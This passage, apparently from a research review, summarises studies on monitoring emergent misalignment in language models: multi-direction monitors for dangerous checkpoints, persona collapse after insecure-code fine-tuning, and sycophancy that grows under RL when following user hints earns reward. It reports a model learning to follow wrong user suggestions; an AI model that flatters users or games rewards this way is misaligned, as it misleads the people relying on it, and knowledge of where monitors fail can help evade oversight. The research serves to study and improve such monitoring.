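The seven directions together held information that the shared axis lacked. In the main test, a monitor using only the shared axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, while one using all seven scores missed 1.8%. A monitor using seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as verbosity and warmth, missed 36.9%. This is good evidence that the set as a whole adds information, but not that each direction measures the trait it is named after. Nghiem and colleagues kept the original directions throughout,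 so their results show how the model moved relative to those directions, not whether the directions merged.

### Fewer dimensions after training on insecure code

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning makes a model worse at keeping characters distinct. They had models play 100 characters and answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were either 0 or 5 was 19% before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

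They then gave three versions of Qwen3-235B descriptions of 1,000 characters and recorded the activation at the end of each prompt. From the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components, they calculated the effective number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

At the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. The decrease was about 7 percentage points larger than any change after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only 0.52 points. Each condition had one training run, so the result might differ with another random seed.

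The number can fall without the model losing any distinctions. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give a value of 4. If the variance along one of them doubles and the others stay the same, the value falls by 11%, to 25/7 (about 3.6), even though no two characters have moved closer together. The characters also came from a general collection that includes, for example, a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. The result is therefore evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model arranges characters in general, but not that deception moved closer to cruelty.

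### Traits that change as a side effect of reinforcement learning

A bad trait can also grow without any shared axis, because it happens to accompany rewarded answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

$T$ is the average trait score of the model's answers, $s$ is the score of one answer, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The first term covers selection, where training makes some answers more common, and the second covers changes in the score of the same answer.

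Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of each agreeing answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.8, the covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.1, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 60%.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options after the user suggested an answer, and it was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were correct 25% of the time or less, or absent, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. The Price equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

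Agreement earned reward even though the reward was not defined in terms of it. A hint that is right half the time is more accurate than a random guess among four options, so a weak model can earn more reward by following it. If there were a single axis of badness, deception and toxicity should have risen too, but the study did not measure whether they did.

The second term matters for anyone who monitors training with a fixed direction. It is zero for a trait scored from the text alone, because an answer that flatters the user is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. A projection score can change even when the text is identical, because training may rotate the direction that represents the trait. Passing the same texts through both checkpoints measures $\Delta s$ directly, but comparing each checkpoint's own answers mixes the two terms.

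In their test on internal features, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the second term was zero by design. Ordinary post-training usually changes the earlier layers too. If the sycophancy score rises during training, a developer therefore needs to revalidate the direction on the new checkpoint before concluding that the model has become more sycophantic.
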